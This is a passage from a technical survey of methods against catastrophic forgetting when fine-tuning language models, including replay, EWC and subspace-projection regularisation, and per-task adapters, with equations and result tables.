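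Replay matters most for tasks that need complex reasoning. Without it, LLaMA-7B forgot program execution and code tasks most severely. In a sample of these failures inspected by hand, over 80% of the outputs were unrelated to the instruction. On most other tasks, the model still attempted the right task but did it worse.

### A controller learned on a small model

InsCL fixes the replay for a stage before that stage begins. But some abilities may start to decline only partway through it. Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026), in *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, train a small neural network to adjust the mixture every 50 gradient steps. This controller receives the model's recent validation losses on the current and earlier tasks, rescaled so that models of different sizes are comparable, along with how fast each loss is changing. It outputs the share of the next batches to draw from each task. During learning,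 its reward at each decision is

$$R = -\Delta \ell_{\text{current}} - \lambda \, \text{mean}_{i \in \text{old}} \max(0, \Delta \ell_i) + \beta S,$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the change in a task's loss and $S$ is a safety score. The controller gains when the current loss falls and loses when old losses rise, with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ setting the balance.

Learning such a controller directly on a large model would be very expensive, because each attempt is a complete run through the stream and the method needs 200 of them. Shihab and colleagues therefore learn it on a 410-million-parameter model, freeze it, and use it on larger ones. This works only if small and large models forget the same tasks. The rank correlation between the forgetting of the 410-million model and that of a 6.9-billion one was 0.90. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, averaged over five sequences of three to five tasks,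 the results were:

| Replay rule | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Accuracy just after each task | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 32.6 | 72.4 | 54.7 |
| Random, 10% | 57.6 | 20.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| Random, 30% | 60.1 | 15.9 | 67.0 | 75.4 |
| More replay where loss is rising | 63.1 | 12.8 | 68.7 | 79.4 |
| InsCL | 63.5 | 12.1 | 68.5 | 80.0 |
| Controller from the small model | 66.9 | 8.6 | 70.4 | 85.8 |
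| Controller learned on Llama 3 itself | 68.1 | 7.1 | 70.6 | 87.0 |

Forgetting here is the average drop from a task's best earlier score. The safety score rises when the model refuses harmful requests and falls when it refuses harmless ones. Using the transferred controller took 2.4 times as much compute as one ordinary run, compared with 121 times for learning the controller on the large model. With random replay, raising the fixed ratio from 10% to 30% reduced forgetting but also made the model learn each new task less well. Simply replaying whatever is getting worse comes within half a point of InsCL, so a developer who wants adaptive replay could reasonably start there.

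The small model is a poor guide for the controller in medicine and law, where it lacks the knowledge that the large model may lose. The claim that the controller never uses future tasks is also open to question. Its inputs exclude them, but each learning episode takes the small model through the entire task sequence. A developer who does not yet know the coming tasks would have to train the controller on other sequences, and Shihab and colleagues test transfer to new models but not to new sequences.

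*Replay on Demand* (2026) uses a simpler signal for continued pre-training, the model's current loss on an old text minus the original model's loss on the same text. When this difference rises, the method increases replay. It needs no task labels, but it can only detect forgetting that shows up in the replay data.

### Generating old examples instead of storing them

A language model can write text, so it can in principle write its own replay data. Sun, Ho and Lee (2019), in *LAMOL*, trained one GPT-2 model both to answer questions and to produce complete training examples. Every example takes the form of a context, a question and an answer. The training loss is

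$$L = L_{\text{QA}} + \lambda L_{\text{LM}},$$

where $L_{\text{QA}}$ covers only the answer, $L_{\text{LM}}$ covers the whole example, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. A special marker at the start tells the model to generate an example rather than answer a question. Before a new task with $n$ examples, the model generates $\gamma n$ old ones, which then join the new data.

With one marker for all tasks, the early tasks' share of the training data shrinks quickly. If $\gamma$ is 0.01, the first task makes up about 1% of the data at the second stage. At the third stage, generated examples are again about 1% of the data, but only about 1% of them resemble the first task, so its share falls to about 0.01%. Sun and colleagues therefore gave each task its own marker and divided the generated examples equally among old tasks. On a stream of five language tasks with $\gamma$ at 0.2, this version averaged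 74.3, compared with 51.5 for sequential fine-tuning, 76.0 for replay of real examples and 76.6 for joint training. *RVAE-LAMOL* (2022) attributes some of the remaining gap to generated examples that do not match the task marker used to produce them.

LAMOL did far worse in the Continual-T0 experiment, finishing below T0's starting score on nearly every measure. Scialom and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting and suggest that the method does not suit free-form writing. Forgetting cannot fully explain the result, because the tweet-writing task came last and LAMOL still scored only 50.1 on it, below T0's 54.4 before the continual training. The adapted method evidently failed to learn the task. T0 had also learned its 50 original datasets without LAMOL's generation loss, so it may never have learned to generate examples of them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against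 this adaptation of LAMOL than against generated replay.

Huang and colleagues' own method, self-synthesised rehearsal, uses the ability of modern models to imitate examples in a prompt. It has three steps:

1. The original base model reads two demonstrations of an old task and writes new examples like them.
2. The latest fine-tuned model discards the outputs and writes its own answers to the generated inputs.
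3. A clustering algorithm selects a varied set of the results for replay.

The base model generates the examples because fine-tuning on narrow tasks weakens a model's ability to learn from a prompt. On the five tasks described earlier, the method scored 52.2 with 200 generated examples per task, while replay of 200 real examples scored 50.3. On ten tasks, generated replay scored 63.2, compared with 61.5 for replay of 10% of the real data and 64.7 for joint training.

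It is surprising that generated examples beat real ones, because *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) had treated replay of real data as a strict upper limit for generated replay. The advantage seems to come from the outputs. When Huang and colleagues kept the real inputs and replaced only the answers with ones from the latest model, the results were also better than with fully real examples. The model already assigns these answers high probability, so training on them disturbs it less. The effect is close to distillation. But if the latest model has already lost part of an old task, replay will train on its degraded answers.

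The method's demonstrations came from 1% of the old training set, the same 20 examples per task that simple replay would have stored. But it worked about as well with demonstrations that were not in the training data, and with inputs alone.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples old tasks from a frozen copy of the model made before each new training stage, without storing examples or prompts. This eliminated forgetting on four arithmetic tasks with a model of only 2 million parameters, but in larger experiments forgetting still depended on the model's capacity, the amount of data and the learning rates. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining both kinds of replay, using conversations sampled from the base model, Nemotron 3 Super, and part of that model's original post-training data.

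The form of replay can also affect how well a model learns new material more than how much it forgets. In one setting of *InstructReplay* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned on new facts, 2.15 points of a 2.22-point advantage came from learning the facts better and only 0.07 from forgetting less. Jiang and colleagues warn that generated text can drift in quality and contain invented content.

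### Using old examples only to constrain the update

A-GEM, which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, introduced for image classification, uses its buffer only to compare two gradients at every step. One, $g$, comes from the current task's batch, and the other, $g_{\text{ref}}$, from a random batch of stored examples. Training uses $g$ unchanged unless their inner product is negative, which signals a conflict. In that case A-GEM replaces $g$ with

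$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g^{\top} g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^{\top} g_{\text{ref}}} \, g_{\text{ref}}.$$

The new step is at right angles to $g_{\text{ref}}$, so to a first approximation it leaves the stored loss unchanged.

In the two-weight model, the weights after task 1 are $(1, 0)$ and task 1's gradient is zero, so the first step on task 2 is unconstrained. Suppose it moves the weights to $(1.1, 0.1)$. Now $g_{\text{ref}} = (0.2, 0)$ and $g = (-3.6, -3.6)$, and their inner product is $-0.72$. The formula gives $\tilde{g} = (0, -3.6)$, which changes only $w_2$. Training continues to $(1.1, 1.9)$, where task 2 is solved and task 1's loss is 0.01, compared with 1 under sequential fine-tuning. A-GEM prevents further damage to task 1, but unlike replay, it never moves $w_1$ back to 1.

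The older GEM, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, has a separate constraint for every earlier task and solves a small optimisation problem at each step, using all the stored examples. A-GEM has a single constraint on the average loss over the stored examples, which takes much less compute but allows one old task to get worse as long as the average does not.

Constraints have done poorly on language tasks compared with ordinary replay. Sun and colleagues tested GEM on three tasks, with a memory equal to 5% of the current task's size. Its average score over six task orders was 42.8, compared with 39.3 for sequential fine-tuning and 79.4 for training directly on the same number of real old examples. This is only one comparison on a small GPT-2, but the large gap suggests that developers who are allowed to keep old examples should train on them directly.

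### Cost, overfitting and coverage

Replay adds training time in proportion to the amount of old data replayed. According to *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), replaying $\rho$ old examples for each new one multiplies computation and disk space by $1 + \rho$, while working memory need not grow. At the last stage of Continual-T0, $\rho$ was 0.57. Similarly, *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment* puts computation per step at double when half of each batch in continual pre-training is replay, and it keeps the buffer on disk. Storage is rarely a problem for text, since tens of thousands of instruction examples take up far less space than the model.

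The larger difficulty is the length of the stream. With $T$ tasks of $n$ examples each, the total number of replayed examples is $rnT(T-1)/2$, which grows with the square of $T$. At $r = 1\%$, the old examples outnumber the new ones from the 102nd task onwards. Even so, training on 100 tasks with replay processes about $150n$ examples in total, compared with about $5{,}050n$ for retraining on everything at each stage. Scialom and colleagues left open whether their results would hold for hundreds or thousands of tasks. A fixed total buffer would cap the number of examples replayed at each stage, but each old task's share would shrink as tasks were added.

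A small buffer also means the model sees the same examples repeatedly, and De Lange and colleagues warn that it may overfit them, learning those particular answers instead of the task. In a stream of 16 tasks with two passes over the data at each stage, the model would train on a fixed sample from the first task 30 more times after that task's own stage. Repetition did less harm in the experiments than one might expect, since 20 examples per task worked well for Llama 2. But scores on old tasks may not capture all of the harm. In the same runs, the average score on tasks the model had not yet trained on was 3.6 with 1% replay and 7.0 with 10%, so the larger buffer seems to have preserved more general ability.

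Replay also works best at protecting the abilities its buffer covers. Huang and colleagues trained Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on the five tasks in turn and measured its general abilities afterwards. Without replay, its win rate against a stronger model's answers fell from 21.1% to 8.8%. With 1% of Alpaca's original instruction data mixed in, it fell only to 19.5%. Even with that replay, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 41.0% to 36.9%, and storing 10% of the data did not help.

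### An applied case, and data that nobody may keep

*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (Li, Lomonaco and Vaccarella, 2026) uses replay in a system that manages computing across cloud and edge machines. An operator writes a request, such as a limit on how much data may cross into the cloud. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model translates the request into settings for a conventional controller, which runs the platform. Training updates only a small adapter and proceeds in eight stages, and the replay buffer keeps 50 examples from each stage.

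The researchers score each answer by running the settings in a simulator. A gap of 0 means that they work as well as the best settings a search found, and a gap of 1 means that they are no better than the defaults. Forgetting is the average growth in this gap on earlier stages:

| Stream | Method | Average gap at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of request at each stage | Sequential | 0.51–0.53 | 0.23–0.26 |
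| | Replay | 0.29–0.33 | 0.03 |
| | Joint training | 0.28 | |
| Same kinds of request, changed prices and capacities | Sequential | 0.74–0.75 | 0.67–0.70 |
| | Replay | 0.17–0.18 | 0.06–0.07 |
| | Joint training | 0.15 | |

Forgetting was worse in the stream where the wording of the requests stayed the same. The instruction there gives no sign that the right answer has changed, so the model has to work it out from the prices and capacities in the input. Replay probably helps because it puts both situations into the same training data, so the model cannot fit both by ignoring the prices. The evidence is limited to a simulator and one small model, and replay was the only protection against forgetting that Li and colleagues tried. Fifty examples may also be a sizeable share of each stage's data, which covered only 36 training contexts.

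Li and colleagues leave methods without replay to future work, for platforms that may not retain past data. Generated replay only partly meets this need. LAMOL trains a model to generate examples like those it learned from, and when those examples are private, this may be no more acceptable than storing the originals. When the original data were never available, public data can be used instead. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* uses open web text in place of a model's undisclosed pre-training data.

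Forgetting is also harder to detect without a buffer. In Li and colleagues' design, a newly tuned adapter replaces the old one only if it performs nearly as well on retained requests. A platform that has deleted its old requests cannot run that check.

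## Regularisation: penalising changes that would harm earlier tasks

Regularisation methods use the old model to limit what new training may change, so a developer can use them even after deleting the old examples. Some methods penalise changes to the weights, while others penalise changes to the model's outputs. Stricter methods remove the part of each update that would harm earlier tasks and apply only the rest.

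### The old solution as a prior

The best-known weight penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Its derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Let $D_A$ be the old task's data and $D_B$ the new task's. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives

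$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B).$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the ordinary training loss on the new task, and the last term does not depend on the weights. All the information about the old task is therefore in $p(\theta \mid D_A)$, the probability of each setting of the weights after training on the old data. This distribution acts as the prior for the new task, and no old example appears in the formula.

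Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a real network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the old weights $\theta^*$, with a separate width for each weight. Minus the logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic, so training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_i\right)^2.$$

Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, and $F_i$ sets the stiffness of the spring. $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information,

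$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log P_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right] \text{ at } \theta = \theta^*,$$

averaged over old inputs $x$ and responses $y$ drawn from the model. If a small change in a weight barely alters the probability of any response, its $F_i$ is close to zero and the weight can move freely. Near a minimum of the old loss, the Fisher information equals the second derivative, so it measures how steeply the old loss would rise, but computing it takes only ordinary gradients.

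### Two weights, and the plain L2 penalty

Suppose that a model has two weights, both at 1 after the old task. The new task's loss is half the square of each weight, which pulls both to 0. The old task's importance is 9 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, and $\lambda$ is 1. For each weight, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}F(w-1)^2, \quad \text{so} \quad w = \frac{F}{1+F}.$$

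The first weight settles at $9/10 = 0.9$ and the second at $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.09$.

The simpler alternative is an L2 penalty, which ties every weight to its old value with the same stiffness. To compare the two fairly, give the L2 penalty the average of the two importances, 4.55:

| Method | First weight | Second weight | Rise in old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 4.55 | 0 |
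| L2 penalty | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| EWC | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

EWC does better than L2 on both tasks. The L2 penalty holds the second weight in place, although the old task hardly depends on it, and lets the first weight move too far.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network that learned to read handwritten digits, where each new task shuffled the pixels in a different fixed way. With an L2 penalty, the network forgot the first task much less than with plain training but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it retained the first task and learned the second, and errors grew only modestly over a longer sequence of tasks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found that EWC forgot much less than plain training and learned new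 tasks slightly less well.

### What the diagonal approximation leaves out

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight separately, so it ignores how weights interact. The full curvature of a loss is a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large to store, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

Because of this, EWC penalises some harmless changes and penalises some harmful ones too little, as the loss $(w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2$ from the earlier two-weight model shows. Only the sum of the weights matters, so raising $w_1$ by 1 and lowering $w_2$ by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, but EWC with $\lambda = 1$ gives this change a penalty of 2. Raising both weights by 1 increases the true loss by 4, and the EWC penalty is again 2.

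Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related weakness when they added noise to the weights of a network trained to play a video game. Noise that was small wherever the Fisher information was large did less damage than uniform noise, so the importance estimates were useful. But noise confined to directions estimated to have no importance did just as much damage as the Fisher-shaped noise. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. In *Sculpting Subspaces*, Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026) say that EWC often falls short on large language models because it omits off-diagonal curvature, although they do not test this directly.

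### Penalising changes in outputs

Weights matter only through the outputs they produce, so a penalty can apply to the outputs instead. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, did this for image classifiers. Before training on the new task, they run the old model on the new task's inputs and record its responses. Training then minimises

$$L = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_c \tilde{p}_{\text{old}}(c \mid x) \log \tilde{p}_\theta(c \mid x).$$

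The first term trains the model to predict the new label $y$. The second, the distillation term, is smallest when the model gives each old class $c$ the same probability as before. The tilde marks probabilities softened by raising each to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescaling them to sum to 1. With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the old model's probabilities for the less likely classes have more effect on the loss. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) uses $T = 2$ and weights the two terms equally.

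The method needs no old data and no importance estimates, but it penalises changes in the model's behaviour only on new inputs. As *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* points out, these may be a poor sample of the old tasks, and the method helps mainly when old and new inputs are similar. If the old task was writing Python and the new one is summarising medical notes, the penalty keeps the model's behaviour steady on medical notes, which may do little to preserve its ability to write Python.

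### Distillation when the output is text

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position of a response. Distillation on text therefore adds up one comparison per position:

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\left(P_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Because all tasks share one vocabulary, the new label and the distillation term pull on the same probabilities, a conflict that image classifiers with separate output units for each task avoid. If the old model gave the correct next token a probability $p$, the combined loss is lowest when the new model gives it

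$$\frac{1 + \lambda p}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, this is 0.55, so the penalty stops the model from becoming confident in the new answer, however long training continues.

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, tested such a penalty on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. They fine-tuned it on financial questions while penalising the reverse KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model. They measured forgetting by the average score on five general benchmarks of science, knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. The model averaged 78.0 before fine-tuning.

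| Penalty strength | Accuracy on financial questions | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 | 23.6 |
| 0.001 | 73.4 | 23.2 |
| 0.01 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| 0.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 |

The penalty did not help at any strength, and the strongest setting made both scores worse. On a set of science questions, the general score stayed between 60.1 and 64.3 at all three penalty strengths, but there was no run without the penalty for comparison. The result fits Luo and colleagues' explanation for reinforcement learning, which is that the penalty measures drift on the new task's text while the forgetting happens on other text.

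The penalty's effect also depends on whether it is computed on the new task's given responses, as here, or on responses that the model writes itself. SDFT, the self-distillation method mentioned earlier, takes the second approach by training the model on its own rewrites of the training data. This text is already probable under the model, so training on it tends to change the model less. Over four domains, SDFT left Qwen3-8B with an average of 60.3 on the general benchmarks, compared with 37.6 for ordinary fine-tuning and 81.0 before training (the untrained score differs slightly from the one above because it comes from a separate evaluation). SDFT therefore did much better than ordinary fine-tuning but still lost about 21 points.

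Training a model on text it wrote itself can also teach it odd habits. When Chavan and colleagues used SDFT to train Olmo-3-7B-Think, another reasoning model, on medical questions, the model began to refer to a "reference solution" that was not in the prompt. Presumably the rewriting step shows the model such a solution, and some mentions of it remain in the training text.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

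A penalty discourages harmful changes but still allows them if the new task's gradient is strong enough. Gradient projection forbids them. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the old tasks depend on, training replaces the gradient $g$ with

$$\tilde{g} = g - U U^{\top} g.$$

In the two-weight model, task 1 depends only on $w_1$, so the protected direction is $(1, 0)$. Training on task 2 can then change only $w_2$, so the weights move straight from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$, which solves both tasks. A-GEM stopped at $(1.1, 1.9)$ because it intervened only after the first step had harmed task 1.

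The protected directions are hard to find in a large network. Older methods such as Gradient Projection Memory record the inputs that reach each layer while the model does the old task. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix, so the layer's old outputs stay the same if the change to the matrix, multiplied by any old $x$, gives zero. Nayak and colleagues object that the stored directions take up more memory with each task. Chavan and colleagues add that nobody can assemble data that represents everything a language model learned in pre-training. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* instead finds directions from the gradients and keeps each new task's directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks.

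Another solution is to read the directions from the weights themselves. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The layer multiplies the component of its input along the direction $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along the output direction $u_i$. The assumption is that directions with large $\sigma_i$ store what the model has already learned, while those with small $\sigma_i$ are mostly spare capacity.

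Nayak and colleagues checked this on Granite 8B. They could remove 99% of the directions in one matrix near the end of the network without lowering the model's benchmark scores. But removing only 10% in the type of matrix that computes attention keys lowered 9 of 12 results.

### Sculpting Subspaces

The method in *Sculpting Subspaces*, Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning (OSFT), updates the original weights and adds no modules. For each new task it takes these steps:

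1. Run about 500 examples from the previous task through the model and compute how similar each layer's output is to its input. Layers that mostly pass information along count as more important.
2. Choose the share of directions to protect in each layer, $0.1 + 0.7I$, where $I$ is the layer's importance, scaled to average 1. A typical layer keeps 80% of its directions.
3. Decompose every weight matrix, freeze the protected directions with the largest $\sigma_i$, and train the rest.
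4. Project the gradients at each step so that the trained directions stay perpendicular to the frozen ones.

A simpler schedule uses no importance scores and freezes a share $(i-1)/n$ of the directions for task $i$ of $n$. This needs no old data, but the developer must know the total number of tasks in advance.

Nayak and colleagues tested the method on TRACE, a stream of eight instruction tasks that include code, arithmetic and several languages, with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The middle column follows from the other two:

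| Method | Final average | Average just after each task | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 23.0 | 30.3 | −8.3 |
| Sequential fine-tuning with one LoRA | 9.2 | 30.7 | −24.6 |
| O-LoRA | 41.3 | 46.7 | −6.2 |
| OSFT | 48.4 | 54.6 | −7.1 |
| Joint training | 52.3 | | |

OSFT came within four points of joint training. Nearly all of its advantage comes from higher scores just after each task, since its backward transfer is only 1.2 points better than that of sequential fine-tuning and slightly worse than O-LoRA's. It is odd that restricted training learned so much more than unrestricted training, which makes the comparison with sequential fine-tuning less informative than the one with O-LoRA.

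On tests of general ability, accuracy after the eight tasks had risen from 46.6 to 47.7 on MMLU but fallen from 26.1 to 7.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On streams of classification tasks with T5-Large, an older and smaller model, OSFT averaged 75.9 over five tasks and 71.3 over fifteen, compared with 75.8 and 69.6 for O-LoRA.

The projection step is essential. When Nayak and colleagues removed it, freezing the protected directions but letting the others drift towards them, Llama 2's accuracy on the five-task stream fell from 79.6 to 31.2.

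### Subspace Tuning

Chavan and colleagues start from the same assumption about singular directions but protect far more of them, 99% by default, and change where the projection happens. Their method, Subspace Tuning (SST), lets the optimiser compute its usual update $\Delta W$ and then applies only

$$\left(I - U_k U_k^{\top}\right) \Delta W \left(I - V_k V_k^{\top}\right),$$

where $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the top $k$ output and input directions. The left factor stops the update from writing to a protected output direction, and the right factor stops it from reading a protected input direction. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, this leaves 41 free directions on each side, so training can adjust only $41 \times 41 = 1{,}681$ independent numbers. A LoRA of rank 8 on the same matrix has 65,536. Matrices that are not square leave more room.

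The projection has to come after the optimiser because most language-model training uses Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. For example, if the free direction in a two-weight model is $(3, 1)$ and the projected gradient lies exactly along it, Adam's first step evens out the two sizes and moves along $(1, 1)$. A fifth of that step, measured by squared length, lies in the protected direction.

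Chavan and colleagues measured this leak by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on eight short completions, such as the capital of France, for 60 steps. They then measured the loss on four unrelated sentences:

| Where the projection acts | Share of the weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| On the gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
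| On the gradient and again on the total change | 0% | 3.28 |
| On Adam's update only (SST) | 0% | 0.13 |

They criticise OSFT for projecting the gradient and for removing only changes that both read from and write to protected directions. The second criticism fits the main formula in *Sculpting Subspaces*, but seems not to fit the implementation described there, which projects the input and output factors separately. The leak through Adam that comes from projecting the gradient should affect both versions.

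SST can also refresh the protected directions by recomputing them from the current weights every 100 or every 10 steps. This gives the model more room to learn and weakens the protection of its original abilities. The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. The averages over the four were:

| Method | Accuracy on the new domain | General benchmarks |
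|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| OSFT | 77.9 | 54.9 |
| SST | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| SST, refreshed every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |
| SDFT | 80.1 | 60.3 |
| SDFT with SST, refreshed every 10 steps | 80.2 | 78.9 |

The retention is impressive, but plain SST did not always learn much. In pathology and medicine, its final accuracy on the domain itself was slightly below the untrained model's, which makes its retention there less impressive. The refreshed version improved on the untrained model in all four domains, and combining it with SDFT gave the best balance of learning and retention. The OSFT runs used settings that Nayak and colleagues published for other models, which may not suit Qwen3.

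SST caused less forgetting in larger Qwen3 models. After five passes over the science data, scores on the general benchmarks fell by 8.0 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 3.6 for the 4-billion one and 0.9 for both the 8- and 14-billion ones. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by 30 to 38 points at every size. The benefit of SST was much smaller for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning. After training on science questions, that model's score on a set of general benchmarks fell from 68.5 to 63.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 62.8 with SST. Part of SST's advantage on Qwen3 may therefore come from how badly ordinary fine-tuning damages reasoning models.

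### Why penalties are rare on large language models

The usual explanations for the scarcity of regularisation methods are that importance estimates take a lot of computing resources, the penalty strength is hard to set, and constraints build up over long streams of tasks. The evidence for these explanations varies in quality.

For each weight, EWC stores the current value, the old value and an estimate of its importance. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes per number, the old values and importance estimates add 28 gigabytes to the 14 that the current weights occupy. One merged set of these extra numbers is enough for all earlier tasks because, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues pointed out, a sum of quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty. Nayak and colleagues argue that methods of this kind need another full-sized set for every task, but that is true only if each task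 keeps its own penalty. Computing the importance estimates takes time proportional only to the numbers of weights and examples. The lack of pre-training data, which Ke and Liu raised, is a more serious obstacle than storage or computing time.

Recent methods avoid much of this overhead. *SPARS* (Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar, 2026) describes estimators that accumulate importance during training or measure, without labels, how sensitive the outputs are. Luo and colleagues' CPO simply records which weights moved most, and it worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reading protected directions from the weights needs no old data. For Llama 2, decomposing all the matrices took Nayak and colleagues about 2 minutes, compared with 25 minutes of training on 7,000 examples. SST's projection added 1.5% to each training step, and refreshing every 10 steps added another 4.7% when the eight processors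 shared the work and 36% when they didn't.

It is less clear that OSFT solves the memory problem. Nayak and colleagues' formula implies that OSFT saves memory only when it trains less than a third of the directions. On TRACE it trained 56% on average, so it would need about a third more memory than full fine-tuning.

The penalty strength $\lambda$ strongly affects performance on both the old and new tasks. In the worked example, $\lambda = 0.1$ leaves the important weight at 0.47, which badly damages the old task, while $\lambda = 10$ holds the unimportant weight at 0.5, which hinders the new task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by search and used 400 for a set of video games. A search needs scores on the old tasks, which are hard to get once the old data are gone.

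Hard constraints also have settings that affect accuracy. Nayak and colleagues report that changing either of the two numbers that control how much OSFT protects by up to 0.05 lowered accuracy by less than a point. But on the five-task stream, halving both numbers cut accuracy from 79.6 to 51.5, and protecting at least 70% of every layer cut it to 48.0. SST was steadier than ordinary fine-tuning across six combinations of learning rate and schedule on the financial questions, but its 99% setting was too tight for Qwen2.5 on science, where Chavan and colleagues had to lower it to 90%.

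Constraints build up because importance is never negative, so each new task can only add to the penalty on changing a weight. Suppose that the second weight in the worked example had an importance of 0.1 to each of ten earlier tasks, all of which left it at 1. Its total importance is then 1, and it settles at 0.5 instead of 0.09. After a hundred such tasks it settles at 0.91, although no single task needs it much. The build-up is easier to see in OSFT's simple schedule, which leaves only an eighth of the directions free for the last of eight tasks. In an earlier version of the OSFT paper, Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025) warned that fixing each task's budget of directions in advance can be a hindrance in long streams of tasks.

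Some methods limit how much of a model's capacity each task uses. Aldaajani and colleagues freeze the most important weights, penalise changes to their neighbours and leave the rest free. This kept over 60% of the weights available for later tasks, though only in image classification. *Harmonizing the Past, Present, and Future* (2026) makes updates to language models sparse, partly to reserve capacity for later tasks.

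Direct evidence of build-up in language models is limited. On T5-Large, the gap between OSFT and joint training grew only from 4.1 points after five tasks to 5.2 after fifteen. Chavan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on finance, pathology and science in turn, and SST with refreshing kept all three skills close to their trained levels. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the finance stage alone lowered pathology by 28 points and science by 18. But three tasks are too few to show whether 41 free directions per side would run out, and Chavan and colleagues leave longer sequences to future work.

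## Architecture: giving tasks their own adapters

Regularisation keeps every task in the same weights, which leaves less capacity for each new task. Architecture methods give new tasks their own parameters and freeze the old ones. Training doesn't change frozen parameters, so they need no penalty or stored examples to protect them.

In the two-weight model from earlier, task 1 leaves the weights at $(1, 0)$. Suppose the developer freezes them there and trains a separate change $\Delta$ for task 2, starting from zero. $\Delta$ ends at $(1, 1)$. The model then solves task 2 with the weights $(2, 1)$ and still solves task 1 without $\Delta$. But if the system applies $\Delta$ to an input from task 1, the loss is 1, the same as after sequential fine-tuning. Separate parameters therefore help only if the system picks the right ones for each input.

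### From growing networks to small modules

Early designs such as progressive neural networks add a new network for each task, freeze the earlier ones and link the new one to them so it can reuse what they compute. Storage grows by roughly a full model per task. Mask methods keep the network's size fixed and learn a mask for each task, usually of zeros and ones, that selects the part of the network the task will use. Madotto, Lin and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Continual Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* that researchers had tested these methods mostly on images, and that the methods do not easily handle inputs whose task is unknown.

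Pre-trained language models made a cheaper version possible. The frozen model already does most of the work, so each task needs only a small module. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 LoRA has only 0.39% as many weights as the matrix itself, so forty tasks with one LoRA each add 15.6%. The modules would match the matrix in size only after 256 tasks. In general, $T$ modules of rank $r$ for a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns add

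$$T \, r \, (d + k)$$

numbers, so the growth is linear in both the number of tasks and the rank. The share of the whole model can be much smaller, because developers often adapt only some of the matrices. At the 35 megabytes per task that the LoRA paper gives for GPT-3, forty modules would take 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 350 for the model.

### One adapter per task

Madotto and colleagues designed AdapterCL for digital assistants that keep acquiring new domains, such as hotels, flights or pizza orders. It adds an adapter on top of each layer of a frozen language model. If $H$ is the layer's output, the adapter computes

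$$\text{ReLU}\left(\text{LN}(H) \, W_E\right) W_D + H.$$

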